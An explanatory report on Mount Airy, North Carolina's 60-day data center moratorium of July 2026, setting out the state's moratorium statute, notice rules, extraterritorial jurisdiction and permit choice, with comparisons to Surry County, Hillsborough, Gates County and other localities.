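# Mount Airy, North Carolina's Pause on Data Center Development

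## What did Mount Airy decide in July 2026?

On July 16, 2026, the Board of Commissioners of Mount Airy, North Carolina, voted unanimously to halt new data center projects for 60 days. The board is the elected governing body of Mount Airy, a city of about 10,700 people in Surry County, in the northwest of the state. A data center is a building or campus that houses computers for storing and processing data, along with their power and cooling equipment. The board's measure is a moratorium, which temporarily bars the granting of a specified kind of development approval. Development approvals are the permits and other official permissions an owner needs before developing land.

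The commissioners held a public hearing before they voted, and nobody spoke. WFDD, the region's public radio station, reported in *Mount Airy joins growing list of communities pausing data center development* that this was unusual, since the subject had set off hours of debate elsewhere in the state. Commissioner Chad Hutchens presented the pause as a practical step. "It's not anti-business," he said, arguing that it would be better for the city and for "whoever the developer may be down the road." His wording suggests that he had no particular company in mind, and WFDD named no project in the city. The pause's length has a legal reason, since North Carolina law sets lighter notice requirements for pauses of 60 days or less.

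An empty hearing is weak evidence of what residents think. In Swain County, in the state's far western mountains, a March 2026 hearing on a possible moratorium ran for more than two hours, and commissioners called it the most crowded public meeting they had seen in their building (WFAE, *Swain County joins the list of WNC communities considering a temporary ban*, 2026). Data centers also met opposition in Surry County, where someone started an online petition, *Say No to Data Center in Surry Co. NC*, on the day of the Mount Airy vote. It soon showed 190 signatures. The signers name no specific project, but they ask county officials to reject any large data center until its effects have been thoroughly studied, and they list worries about water, noise and the loss of farmland. One plausible explanation for the silence in Mount Airy is that the pause was short and affected no applicant, so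 neither opponents nor supporters of data centers had much reason to speak.

### Computers, megawatts and the demand from AI

Data centers stored the world's email and photographs long before the present boom. Advances in AI and in cloud computing, which is renting computing power over the internet, then created a need for many more servers, the computers that data centers house. Training a large AI model can take thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and answering users' requests takes more chips for as long as the model is in service.

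Developers and officials usually give a data center's size in megawatts, or millions of watts, which measure the rate at which it can draw electricity. A site that draws 100 megawatts for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours. Power is a better measure of size than floor area because two buildings with the same footprint can hold very different amounts of equipment. A site that draws more power needs a larger grid connection and more cooling, because the computers turn almost all of their electricity into heat. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually needing 100 megawatts or more, built for a cloud or AI company.

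WFDD (2026) reported that Mount Airy's measure applied to new projects and mentioned no size threshold. It also reported that Greensboro, a larger city in the same part of the state, was considering a 120-day moratorium in August 2026 that would apply only to facilities with a power demand above 10 megawatts. That threshold would exempt the server room of a bank or hospital.

Pauses had become common in North Carolina by the time Mount Airy voted. *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026) described communities of all sizes blocking new data centers in June, from Charlotte, the state's largest city, to Boiling Spring Lakes, a small city near the coast.

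### How zoning governs what an owner may build

A moratorium suspends existing rules on land use. Cities and counties set these rules mainly through zoning, which divides their territory into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. In Albemarle County, Virginia, a resident asked whether a data center company with a "by right" use could buy any property in the county and build on it. The county's *Data Center Regulations* explains that it could not, because every property has a zoning designation that allows some uses by right and others only with a special use permit.

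A by-right use is one that staff must approve, without a vote of the governing board, if it meets the written standards. Albemarle County's example is a house in a residential district. The owner still needs a building permit, and the house must meet the building code, the erosion rules and the setbacks (minimum distances from the edges of the lot), but the neighbors' opinions don't affect the permit.

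In the spring of 2026, eight of Charlotte's zoning districts allowed data centers by right, including on land next to homes and in the heart of Uptown, the business center, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026). Developers were building under those rules faster than city leaders could respond.

A special use permit gives the local government more say. A board holds a hearing, takes evidence on the particular project and decides whether it meets standards already in the ordinance. The board must apply those standards to the evidence, and it cannot refuse a permit solely because residents oppose the project.

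If a zoning district does not allow a use at all, the landowner can ask for a rezoning, which changes the district that applies to that land. Rezoning is a policy choice, and the governing board has wide freedom to refuse. A developer called The Drox Group asked to rezone 129 acres across from the town hall of Rural Hall, a small town in Forsyth County, for a hyperscale data center. In June 2026 the joint planning board of Winston-Salem and Forsyth County voted to recommend denial, and the residents who had packed the meeting room applauded (WFAE, *Planning Board recommends denying rezoning for proposed Rural Hall data center*, 2026). The final decision lay with the county.

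A local government can also change its rules through a text amendment, which changes the wording of the zoning ordinance, such as by adding a definition or standard, and applies to every property that the wording covers. In Stokes County, which borders Surry County to the east, the planning board scheduled a hearing in June 2026 on several such changes, including a formal definition of a data center. Laissle (2026), a reporter at WFDD, noted that the hearing came only days after residents voiced concerns about a data center that a developer proposed for the town of Walnut Cove. Randolph County, which already had a data center ordinance, amended it in August to require closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water.

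Amending a zoning ordinance takes time because staff have to draft the changes, a planning board has to review them, and the governing board has to hold a hearing. In the meantime, a city can receive an application for a project that nobody had in mind when writing the ordinance. A moratorium holds off such projects while the city works on the amendments. Durham County officials told residents that their own pause would give staff time to study the issues, talk with the people affected and draft amendments to the county's development ordinance. A moratorium does not change the zoning text, so a city that adopts no amendments during those weeks ends up with the same rules as before.

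Charlotte's city council adopted a 150-day moratorium on June 8, 2026, which ends on November 5. Until then, developers may not apply to build new data centers, but those who had approval before June 8 may still build and operate as planned, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Local moratoriums differ in scope. Gates County's *Data Center Moratorium*, from the state's northeast, also covers cryptocurrency mining, which likewise fills buildings with computers that use a lot of power. The county commissioners relied on section 160D-107 of the General Statutes, which authorizes all such pauses in North Carolina.

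### The city and the land around it

Mount Airy is the largest municipality in Surry County, though the county seat is Dobson. Many Americans know it as the birthplace of the actor Andy Griffith and the supposed model for Mayberry, the fictional town of his television show. The 2020 census counted 10,676 people in the city and 71,359 in the county, so the city has about 15 percent of the county's people on about 2 percent of its land. The draft *Surry County Land Use Plan*, by Piedmont Triad Regional Council, the area's planning agency for local governments, shows the city growing from 7,156 residents in 1990 to 10,388 in 2010 and then levelling off. The county's economy relies on agriculture, the automotive trade, advanced manufacturing and metal fabrication, according to Surry County Schools' *About Surry County*.

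It is uncertain whether the city has room for a large data center. Piedmont Triad Regional Council's *Surry County Land Development Plan Update* (2017) includes notes from a December 2017 meeting between the council's staff and Andy Goodall, who attended for Mount Airy. The notes record that the existing industrial stock was too small and not ready for development or redevelopment, and that the city was considering an update to its zoning ordinance. They are nearly nine years older than the vote, and sites may have come onto the market since. A 129-acre site, the size of the one in Rural Hall, would take up about 1.7 percent of the city's land. A developer looking for that much open ground would find far more of it outside the city limits.

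Planning jurisdiction is the area in which a city or county applies its own zoning. In North Carolina, a city zones the land within its limits and the county zones the rest, apart from land that other municipalities regulate. A county's moratorium applies only within the county's planning jurisdiction. Weaver reported in *Harnett County Imposes Moratorium On Data Centers* that the one-year pause in Harnett County, south of Raleigh, applied to unincorporated areas, meaning land outside any city or town. Surry County's pause in June 2026 therefore did not by itself cover Mount Airy, and the city's commissioners had to adopt their own if they wanted one.

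Some towns cannot impose a moratorium. In April 2026, residents of Rural Hall asked their mayor, Terry Bennett, why the town had not enacted one while it waited for the county to decide on The Drox Group's request. Bennett said that Rural Hall has no planning department and therefore no zoning ordinance of its own, so it has no legal authority to impose a pause (Laissle, 2026). The town could only try to persuade Forsyth County.

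Mount Airy has its own zoning, and its jurisdiction may well extend beyond the city limits. North Carolina cities can regulate development in a belt of land around them, a power called extraterritorial jurisdiction. The practice grew out of the building boom after the Second World War, when much new development went up unregulated just outside city limits. Owens's *Can a City Really Zone Land Outside the City?* traces it to 1949, when Raleigh, Chapel Hill, Gastonia and Tarboro obtained the power to plan for one mile beyond their limits. Ten years later the legislature made it available to cities across the state.

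*Extraterritorial Jurisdiction in a Nutshell*, a guide from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, explains the current rules. A city may create this jurisdiction outside its limits by ordinance after notifying the affected landowners and holding a hearing. A city of fewer than 10,000 people may extend it up to one mile. A city of 10,000 to 25,000, such as Mount Airy, may extend it up to two miles, but needs the county's consent for anything past the first mile. It also needs consent for the first mile if the county already applies both zoning and subdivision rules there.

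Inside the belt, the city controls zoning and other development regulation, and the county keeps the rest, including noise ordinances and trash collection. The city levies no property tax there and need not extend its water and sewer lines. This division would be awkward for a data center because the city would decide whether a developer could build it, the county would handle noise complaints, and the city would collect no property tax unless it annexed the site.

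A state law from 2001 is the best available evidence on whether Mount Airy has such a belt. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2001-101* (2001), which applies only to Mount Airy and Surry County, provided for a nine-member city planning board once the city extended its jurisdiction one mile beyond its limits. The city would appoint five members and the county four. The distance fits the city's size at the time, which was 8,484 residents in the 2000 census. A legislature has little reason to pass such a law for a single city unless that city is planning the extension, so Mount Airy probably did go ahead. However, the law is conditional and does not prove that the city acted or that the belt exists today. The official boundary map would show whether it does, since any city with a belt must keep one in the clerk's office and record it with the county's register of deeds.

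A one-mile belt around Mount Airy would add about 15 square miles if the city were a perfect circle, more than the area of the city itself. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 2*, the part of the planning statute that deals with jurisdiction, bars a city from using a power in its belt that it is not using inside its limits. Because a moratorium was in force inside the city, the city commissioners could apply it to the belt as well. The county's development rules apply in the belt only if the city's governing board formally requests them and the county commissioners agree. Without such an agreement, the county's much longer pause did not cover any land in the belt, which depended on the city's 60-day pause.

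### Surry County's two votes

In early June 2026, about six weeks before Mount Airy acted, the Surry County Board of Commissioners enacted a 60-day moratorium on development approvals for data centers. The county board is separate from the city's board of the same name. County officials said there were no applications in the area, but they wanted to be ready and were concerned that existing regulations did not address facilities with such large effects. In the ordinance, the commissioners cited energy consumption, water use and noise, according to WFAE's *Surry County enacts 60-day data center development moratorium*.

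The county attorney, Howard Jones, told the commissioners that the county would "take a pause, so that we can put some work into this." He said that adopting the pause did not mean the county would refuse data centers or believed they should never be allowed. Hutchens made much the same point in Mount Airy. Neither statement binds the boards to any later decision, and after studying the matter, either board could still write rules so strict that few projects could meet them.

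Staff were to begin drafting amendments to the county's development ordinances at once, and the commissioners would review them on June 15. The board could then either schedule a public hearing on the changes or extend the moratorium. Staff started drafting but could not finish in the time available. WHQR's *Surry County considers 24-month data center moratorium* reports that Adrienne Gardner, the county's development services director, asked for 24 months. Gardner told the commissioners that the planning board considered the issue critically important to residents, and she called it "complex." The commissioners set a hearing for July 20.

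That Monday, four days after the vote in Mount Airy, they unanimously approved a two-year moratorium that extends the first and runs to about the middle of 2028. Jones explained in WFAE's *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium* that the board must appoint a steering committee to research the subject and advise it. He suggested that the members visit a data center and talk to local power providers and environmental officials. He said much of the information in circulation was polarized and people were treating the question as "all black and white."

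Other nearby counties made different decisions. In July, Laissle (2026) reported in *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium* that Davie County had approved a one-year pause. In October, Davidson County chose stricter rules without a moratorium (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*).

Surry County's experience suggests that 60 days was a tight schedule for Mount Airy. Gardner had requested a two-year pause in June, so the city's commissioners chose a period that the county's planners had already found too short for the same job. The commissioners may have had a narrower task in mind, such as adding a definition and a few standards to the city's ordinance, which would take less time than studying a whole industry. Or they may have meant the 60 days as a first step before a longer pause, as the county had done. Hutchens's published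 remarks fit either explanation.

### When the 60 days ran out

Sixty days from July 16 is Monday, September 14, 2026. As of early December, no public record, such as an ordinance, minutes or a news report, had been found showing whether the city extended the pause, let it lapse or adopted new rules.

A moratorium ends on its set date unless the board acts again, so without further action by Mount Airy's commissioners, city staff had to start accepting data center applications again in mid-September under the existing zoning ordinance. Land under county zoning would stay closed to such projects for nearly two more years. The city, along with any surrounding land it regulates, would then have been the obvious place for a developer interested in the area to apply.

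Land just outside the city's jurisdiction could also come under the city's full authority through annexation, which an owner can petition for. The city's commissioners would have to approve the annexation and then assign the land a zoning district, but they would be deciding with a specific project in front of them. A pause adopted in advance is meant to avoid that situation.

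## What does North Carolina law require of a moratorium?

The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*, a section of the state's planning statute, allows a city or county to halt development approvals temporarily. The local governing board must first hold a hearing, and the ordinance must state the board's reasons, an end date and a schedule of work. The board can extend the pause only on stricter terms.

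The legislature wrote the power to adopt moratoria into law in 2005, according to a 2023 summary by David Owens of the UNC School of Government. Unlike some states, North Carolina does not let local governments use a quick procedure to adopt an interim zoning ordinance while they prepare a permanent one (known as stopgap zoning), so a board that wants to delay a new land use while it writes rules generally turns to a moratorium. When the School of Government surveyed cities and counties in 2008, nearly 20 percent of those that responded had adopted one in the previous three years. The typical moratorium lasted six months, compared with Mount Airy's 60 days, and the most common reason was the need to write rules for a particular land use.

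### Which approvals a city can halt

A local government may suspend "any development approval required by law." According to Owens, these approvals include zoning permits, building permits, sign permits and subdivision plats (the maps that divide land into lots). The UNC School of Government's *Annotated Text of Chapter 160D*, a 2019 edition of the planning statute with notes, explains that "development approval" covers decisions in which staff or a board apply existing standards to a project, but not policy decisions by a governing board, such as rezonings.

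Gates County's *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers* nonetheless includes rezoning requests among the applications the county will not accept for a year. This probably has little effect on whether a project goes ahead, since commissioners who dislike a data center can refuse to rezone land for it at any time. If the clause is valid, it mainly spares them from considering the request.

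The statute also bars local governments from using a moratorium to gain time to write plans or regulations for residential uses. *Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady, 2023), a guide for local officials, interprets this as a limit on the reason for a moratorium, not on the kinds of building it can affect. A county could not stop apartment projects to write stricter apartment rules, but it could apparently stop all new development, including homes, if its water and sewer systems had no capacity left.

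A pause on data centers alone does not raise this problem. It would arise if Mount Airy froze all construction while rewriting its whole zoning ordinance, because that ordinance also governs houses. Gates County exempted one- and two-family homes from its moratorium anyway.

The law sets no maximum length for a moratorium. The duration must be reasonable given the conditions that led to the pause, and no longer than needed to resolve them. A board has to justify the length by the work it plans to do. A city that needs only a definition and a few standards would struggle to defend the two years that Surry County adopted, while a county that has to study water, noise and power from scratch has a better case. The same test applies to short pauses, so a board that planned no work could not justify even 60 days.

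### Why the first pause is often 60 days

Before adopting a moratorium, a governing board must hold a legislative hearing, the kind of public hearing held before any local rule is adopted or changed. The only exception is for an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety. Commissioners would struggle to claim such a threat from data centers that nobody has proposed. The notice the board must give depends on how long the moratorium would last.

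For a moratorium of 60 days or less, the board has to publish one notice in a local newspaper at least seven days before the hearing. For one of 61 days or more, it has to follow the procedure for zoning changes in section 160D-601, part of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 6. Development Regulation*. Under that procedure, the notice must run in two successive calendar weeks and first appear 10 to 25 days before the hearing, counting the day of the hearing but not the day of publication. An extension that brings the total to 61 days or more also has to follow the zoning procedure.

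WFDD reported that Mount Airy's commissioners held their hearing and voted on July 16. For a pause of up to 60 days, the city had to publish notice by July 9. For a longer pause, it had to publish a first notice between June 21 and July 6 and another in the following calendar week. If the city had not published the first notice by July 6, a longer pause would have had to wait for a later meeting.

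Hillsborough, a town in Orange County, used both procedures within a month in 2026, first to adopt a 60-day pause and then to extend it to a year.

| | 60 days or less | 61 days or more |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper notices | One | Two, in successive calendar weeks |
| First notice | At least 7 days before the hearing | 10 to 25 days before the hearing |
| First notice for a July 16 hearing | By July 9 | June 21 to July 6 |
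| Hillsborough's notices | May 20, for a May 27 hearing | June 10 and 17, for a June 22 hearing |

How the days are counted can determine whether a moratorium exceeds 60 days and therefore requires the longer notice. Hillsborough's pause was to run from May 28 to July 27. That is 60 days if the count excludes the first day, as the notice rules do, but 61 if it includes both dates.

On paper, the shorter procedure saves three days and one advertisement, though it saves about a week in a town whose newspaper prints weekly. The longer procedure is still fairly quick. After the Charlotte council's May 11 meeting, the plan was to hold a hearing on May 26 and act on June 8, according to slides prepared for a council committee (City of Charlotte, 2026). That schedule allowed for the two-week notice required for a pause of more than 60 days. The council adopted its 150-day moratorium on June 8, four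 weeks after the May meeting. Newspaper notice alone therefore seems too small a burden to explain why boards start with 60 days.

Planning board review can add more time. Durham's city council expected to consider a two-year ban in the spring of 2026, but the joint city-county planning commission had not reviewed the ordinance, so the council could adopt only a 60-day moratorium, according to INDY Week. In Fayetteville, Assistant City Attorney Victoria Curtis told the council that a moratorium needed separate hearings before the planning commission and the council, according to CityView's *Fayetteville City Council approves 4 month delay in data center moratorium*.

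The statute does not clearly require planning board review of a long moratorium. Section 160D-107 refers boards to section 160D-601 for notice and hearing, and that section does not mention planning boards. Section 160D-604 requires planning board review of every zoning amendment but makes it optional for other development regulations, unless a local ordinance calls for it. The requirement may therefore depend on the city's own code or on whether its lawyers treat a moratorium as a zoning amendment. If they advise the review, 60 days may be the longest pause the governing board can adopt quickly.

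### Projects that a moratorium does not stop

Some projects can continue during a moratorium unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. A developer may build if it has a valid building permit or an approved site-specific vesting plan, or has spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on an earlier valid approval. These exemptions protect vested rights, the legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when it was approved. The law also exempts projects whose special use permit applications the local government has accepted as complete, and subdivision plats it accepted for review before "the call for a hearing" on the moratorium.

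The legislature did not define that call. Owens thinks it is probably the moment when the governing board authorizes staff to advertise the hearing, or when the formal notice process otherwise begins. Owens applies this cutoff to both special use permits and plats, while Lovelady applies it only to plats. If a developer applied for a special use permit after seeing the notice, and the city accepted the application as complete before the vote, the project would be exempt from the moratorium on Lovelady's reading but not on Owens's.

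A developer subject to the pause can still benefit from submitting a complete application before it takes effect. When the city resumes processing, the permit choice rule lets the applicant choose the rules that were in effect when they applied. The seven-day notice gives developers less warning than the longer procedure, which is another practical reason for a board to start with 60 days.

### Four written statements

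A moratorium ordinance must contain four statements when the board adopts it. The board has to:

1. describe the problem, the alternatives to a moratorium that it considered, and why they were inadequate;
2. identify the approvals it is halting and how the halt will address the problem;
3. set an end date and explain why that much time is reasonably necessary;
4. list the actions it will take during the pause, with a schedule.

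Gates County's commissioners considered relying on existing permits or immediately amending the zoning ordinance instead of adopting a moratorium. They rejected both alternatives because neither would provide specific standards on matters such as noise, setbacks and utility capacity. The Town of Hillsborough's *Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratoria on Development Approvals for Data Centers* (2026) says more briefly that the town considered alternatives, such as amending its development ordinance immediately, and found them impractical.

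Hillsborough defined the scope of its pause more thoroughly. Its definition of a data center includes a dedicated space within a building, which could describe a server room in a hospital or bank, so the town exempted equipment that only supports a site's main use. The town also named its extraterritorial jurisdiction, the area just outside the town limits. If Mount Airy has such a jurisdiction, similar wording in its ordinance would make clear whether the pause applied there.

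For the fourth statement, Gates County divided its year into overlapping stages:

- **Months 1 to 4:** study the effects on energy, water, noise and land use, in consultation with local utilities and the UNC School of Government.
- **Months 4 to 6:** draft amendments, including suitable zoning districts, setbacks, noise limits and conditions on utility capacity.
- **Months 6 to 10:** hold public workshops and planning board meetings on the draft.
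- **Months 10 to 12:** obtain the planning board's recommendation, hold public hearings and consider the final amendments.

The published copy leaves the start and end dates blank. The county would have had to fill them in, because the statute requires an end date at the time of adoption.

The county's study stage alone takes about twice as long as Mount Airy's entire pause. A city that copies a neighbor's definition could need less time, because it has less to do than a rural county that starts by studying the whole subject. Mount Airy's ordinance also had to include a schedule, which would show whether the commissioners planned to finish new rules by mid-September.

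### Could Mount Airy write new rules in 60 days?

A short pause would most likely lead to a text amendment that defines data centers and sets standards for them. The city must send any zoning amendment to its planning board for review. The commissioners cannot do this review themselves because the law requires a separate board, but they may reject the board's advice, and they may act without it if the board sends no written report within 30 days. They must also hold a hearing announced by two newspaper notices, as they would for a long moratorium, and approve a brief statement on whether the amendment is consistent with the city's land-use plan.

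These steps can fit into 60 days. Mount Airy's pause ran to September 14. If the commissioners held the hearing and voted that day, they could refer a draft to the planning board as late as August 15 and still allow the full 30 days for review. City staff would then have 30 days after the July vote to study the subject and write the amendment. The newspaper notices could run during the review, because the commissioners have to wait for the board's report or the end of the 30 days before they act, but not before they advertise the hearing. If they wanted the report before advertising, they would need it by September 4, and staff would have only 20 days.

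In practice there would have been less time, because boards meet on fixed dates. A planning board that meets monthly might have had one chance to discuss the draft, and if its members wanted changes, the next meeting could easily have fallen after the deadline. WFAE reported in June that Surry County's staff had asked for 24 months, which suggests that drafting can also be slow.

Section 160D-601 also bars a local government from down-zoning land without the written consent of every owner whose property is affected. Down-zoning means reducing the density or the uses allowed on a piece of land. On non-residential land, it also includes making an existing building or use nonconforming, meaning that it no longer complies with the current rules. If Mount Airy's ordinance already allowed data centers in some district, prohibiting them there would probably have counted as down-zoning and required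 the written consent of every owner in that district.

Sixty days was therefore long enough for a narrow amendment if staff already had a model to work from and the planning board met at the right time, but too short for a broader study of power, water and noise followed by public workshops.

### How Hillsborough turned 60 days into a year

A local government can extend or renew a moratorium only if it has taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it proposed in the original ordinance and new facts and conditions warrant more time. The ordinance that extends or renews the pause must repeat the four statements and identify the new facts. Because these conditions cover renewals, a board probably cannot avoid them by letting a pause lapse and adopting another for the same purpose. A board that adopts a year at the outset is less likely to have to meet them than one that starts with 60 days.

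In a May 11 resolution, Hillsborough's commissioners announced that they intended to write rules for data centers, consider a moratorium of 60 days or less and explore a longer one (Town of Hillsborough, 2026). Staff placed a single notice in a local newspaper on May 20, seven days before the hearing, according to the Town of Hillsborough's *Agenda Abstract* (2026) for May 27.

Nobody from the public came to that hearing. Planning manager Shannan Campbell told the board that the town's development ordinance did not recognize data centers as a land use and that staff needed time to study them, according to the draft minutes in the Town of Hillsborough's *Board of Commissioners Work Session and Budget Workshop* (2026). All four commissioners present voted for the pause.

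In the May ordinance, the town promised that staff would spend the first 30 days studying other communities' rules and the effects of data centers. In the final 30 days, it expected to consider and adopt amendments, along with any needed changes to its rules on extending utilities. The pause would end early if the town adopted the new rules before July 27.

The 30 days scheduled for adopting the amendments fell almost entirely within the summer break of Hillsborough's board, which does not conduct business in July. In the Town of Hillsborough's *Agenda Abstract* (2026) for June 22, staff gave the break as the reason for an extension. On that date, 26 days after adopting the 60-day pause, the board extended it to May 27, 2027. Eight residents spoke at the hearing, all in support, according to the Town of Hillsborough's *Town Board Meeting Summary* (2026).

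The turnout somewhat supports the idea that Mount Airy's hearing was empty because the pause was short. Durham is a counterexample. Residents there lined up to speak before the council adopted a 60-day pause, though some had expected a much longer ban and were disappointed.

Hillsborough's June ordinance has the same title as its May ordinance and most of the same text. It lists no finished study or draft amendment. Staff would "continue to study" the effects of data centers for another 60 days, and the town would consider amendments as soon as practicable after that. The ordinance says the board and staff needed more time to study the issues thoroughly and to check any new rules against the town's sustainability plan and other adopted plans. It does not mention the July break or identify any fact or condition as new.

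The town has a reasonable argument that it met the condition on promised steps. The study period had not ended by June 22, and the board could not feasibly adopt amendments before staff had written them. Its argument on new facts is much weaker. The commissioners presumably knew about their summer break in May, and any unfinished study needs more time, so the condition would have almost no effect if that need were enough to meet it.

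Hillsborough could have avoided this difficulty by waiting until June and adopting a single one-year moratorium under the longer procedure. But a developer could then have applied during the nearly four weeks without a pause. A board with no known applicant might accept that risk, especially if its lawyers doubted they could justify an extension later.

Other local governments turned 60-day pauses into much longer ones. On June 15, Durham's city council extended its early May pause to twelve months, according to the Haw River Assembly's *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption*. Surry County's commissioners extended their pause about six weeks after their original vote.

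To do the same at a hearing on September 14, Mount Airy would have needed to publish its first notice between August 20 and September 4. The city could also have cited a more convincing new fact than any in Hillsborough's ordinance, because the county's two-year pause came after the city's vote and made land under the city's zoning more attractive to developers.

### Review in court

Anyone aggrieved by a moratorium can ask a state court to stop its enforcement. The trial court must schedule an expedited hearing, and both trial and appellate courts must give the case priority. The local government has the burden of showing that it followed the required procedure.

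This rule requires the local government to show "compliance with the procedural requirements of this subsection," but the subsection deals only with court review and contains no procedure for adopting a moratorium. Owens takes the phrase to mean the procedural requirements for adoption in the statute as a whole, so Mount Airy would have to prove that it published its notice by July 9, held the hearing and included the four statements. Lovelady describes the burden more broadly, as covering the statutory requirements for moratoria, so the town might also have to prove that 60 days was a reasonable length.

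The burden of proof could decide a lawsuit over an extension like Hillsborough's. The board must identify new facts in the ordinance itself, so a court could well treat that requirement as procedural and ask the town to point to the passage that satisfies it. A developer would also have more reason to sue over a year's delay than over a 60-day pause, which could expire before even an expedited case ended.

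## Why pause when no developer has applied?

North Carolina law lets applicants keep the rules that were in force when they filed, so it is usually too late for a city to write rules for a project once the developer has applied. Many local ordinances do not mention data centers and may treat one as a warehouse or factory that staff have to approve. A city can deal with both problems by adopting a moratorium before anyone applies, provided it finishes the new rules before the moratorium ends.

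### Ordinances that do not name data centers

When someone proposes a use that a zoning ordinance does not list, planning staff have to decide which listed category it fits, if any. Data centers are hard to classify because they look like warehouses and employ few people for their size, but run day and night and can draw as much power as heavy industry.

Boiling Spring Lakes, a small coastal city, adopted a year-long moratorium in June 2026. According to the report its planning staff gave their board beforehand, City of Boiling Spring Lakes' *Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers* (2026), the city's development ordinance did not define data centers or set standards for them. Someone could therefore interpret a data center as a general industrial, warehousing or office use, which certain districts might allow by right. Staff would then have to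 approve it if it met the standards for that use. Warehouse standards are likely to cover matters such as setbacks and truck access, but unlikely to limit the constant noise of cooling equipment.

A planner's interpretation has carried more weight since July 2026. That year's state budget act lets anyone with legal standing, such as a qualifying property owner, ask a local government in writing how its rules apply to a given set of facts. The answer binds the government and the person who asked unless a board or court changes it, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *North Carolina's 2026 Budget Bill Makes Sweeping Changes to Land Use*. A developer could therefore get a letter classifying data centers as warehouses before applying for anything. A moratorium probably would not prevent this, because the letter interprets the rules and does not give permission to build. But the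 letter would be of little use if the city changed the wording of its rules before the developer applied.

Published accounts of Mount Airy's vote do not describe how the city's ordinance treated data centers. Surry County officials cited a gap in their own regulations as a reason for their first pause, and the city's commissioners may have had the same concern.

### The permit choice rule

Under North Carolina's permit choice rule, if a local government changes its rules after someone applies for a permit but before it decides on the application, the applicant may choose which version applies. The North Carolina General Assembly's statute, *Permit Choice*, covers zoning permits, site plans, special use permits and building permits, among others. An applicant who chooses the old version does not have to wait for the city to finish its amendment.

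The legislature adopted the rule in 2014 and extended it to zoning in 2015. Lovelady's *Permit Choice Rule for Development Regulations* describes a landowner who applies to build an auto repair shop on a prominent downtown corner. The town council, alarmed to learn that its ordinance still allows such a business there, quickly amends it to prohibit such shops. Because the owner applied before the change, they can still choose the original rules. The application must meet every standard in the version the owner chose, so approval is not automatic.

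Permit choice applies while a developer is waiting for a decision. Once the city issues a permit, the developer has vested rights, which by statute date back to the day of filing. A local permit normally expires after a year unless substantial work has begun.

For a large project, one early application can protect more than one permit from later rule changes. North Carolina General Assembly's *Permit choice and vested rights* lets an applicant who needs several local permits apply the rules in force at the first application to all of them, as long as the later applications come within 18 months of the first approval. A phased development of at least 25 acres gets longer protection if its master plan shows the type and intensity of each phase. Once the city approves the site plan for the first phase, the rules in force at that time apply to the entire development for seven years. A data center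 campus could easily meet the acreage requirement, and an approval in late 2026 would protect it until late 2033.

Applicants lose their choice of rules if they ask the city to put an application on hold for six consecutive months or fail to answer its questions for that long. The rules in effect when the review resumes then apply. A moratorium should not count toward the six months because the city imposes it.

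Until 2026, the rule did not apply to rezoning requests. The budget act, which the governor signed on July 7, nine days before Mount Airy's vote, extended the rule to them effective July 1. A governing board can still refuse to rezone the land, but if it agrees, the developer may be able to build under the older wording. The North Carolina Bar Association warns that an application for a conditional rezoning (one tied to conditions for a particular site) may lock in the current rules. This gives a city a stronger reason to stop accepting rezoning requests during a pause, as Gates County did, although it is doubtful that the moratorium statute covers them.

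### Two developers, two weeks apart

An example with dates shows how a moratorium affects permit choice. Suppose Mount Airy's ordinance allowed warehouses by right in an industrial district, and staff would have treated a data center as a warehouse. One developer files a complete application for a zoning permit on July 9, 2026, a week before the moratorium begins. Another tries to file the same application on July 23, a week after the moratorium begins. On September 14, as the pause ends, the commissioners adopt new rules that require a special use permit and limit noise.

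If staff have not yet approved the July 9 application when the moratorium takes effect, they stop work on it. But Lovelady explains that permit choice survives a moratorium. When processing resumes in mid-September, after a two-month delay, this developer can choose the rules in effect on July 9, and staff must approve the plans if they meet the warehouse standards.

A developer who arrives on July 23 cannot file an application until the pause ends. By then, new rules will have replaced the old ones, and the project will need a special use permit.

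The second result depends on the city refusing the application. If staff accepted it on July 23 and set it aside, the developer could argue that permit choice applied because the filing came before the amendment. The moratorium statute favors the city on this point, since it expressly preserves permit choice only for applications submitted before the pause takes effect. Boiling Spring Lakes' staff avoided the argument by recommending that the city stop both accepting and processing applications.

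The results change if the city finishes its rules late or never pauses at all:

| Developer first tries to file | Pause, with new rules on September 14 | Pause, with new rules in October | No pause, with new rules on September 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Old or new rules | Old or new rules | Old or new rules |
| July 23 | New rules only | Old or new rules, if the developer files between the end of the pause and the October vote | Old or new rules |

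The pause helps the city only against developers who apply later, and only if the commissioners adopt the new rules before the pause ends. If they were still drafting the rules in late September, a developer who had waited through the summer could apply then and stay under the old rules.

The July 9 application also has to count as submitted. Lovelady says a request scribbled on a napkin would not be enough, but a city cannot reject an application over a trivial omission. Lovelady suggests cities confirm in writing when an application is complete, so that permit choice has a clear starting date. July 9 was also the last day Mount Airy could publish notice of its hearing. If the city waited until then, a developer who learned of the plan from the newspaper had a week to assemble a complete application.

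### Officials who acted early

Gordon Hargrove, the city manager of Boiling Spring Lakes, told Carolina Public Press that the main reason for the city's pause was that its development ordinances did not address data centers. No developer had proposed one there. Hargrove said that growth in Brunswick County had already raised concerns about water and sewer capacity, and that the pause gave the city a chance to decide "if and how we want them." The only cost of the pause that staff listed was the newspaper advertisement for the hearing.

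Commissioner Matt Mizell of Davidson County, south of Winston-Salem, argued for early action more directly. On July 15, the day before Mount Airy's vote, the county board told its staff to draft a six-month moratorium. Mizell knew of no data center company with plans for the county but told WFDD that the time to adopt a moratorium "is not when there is one in progress ..."

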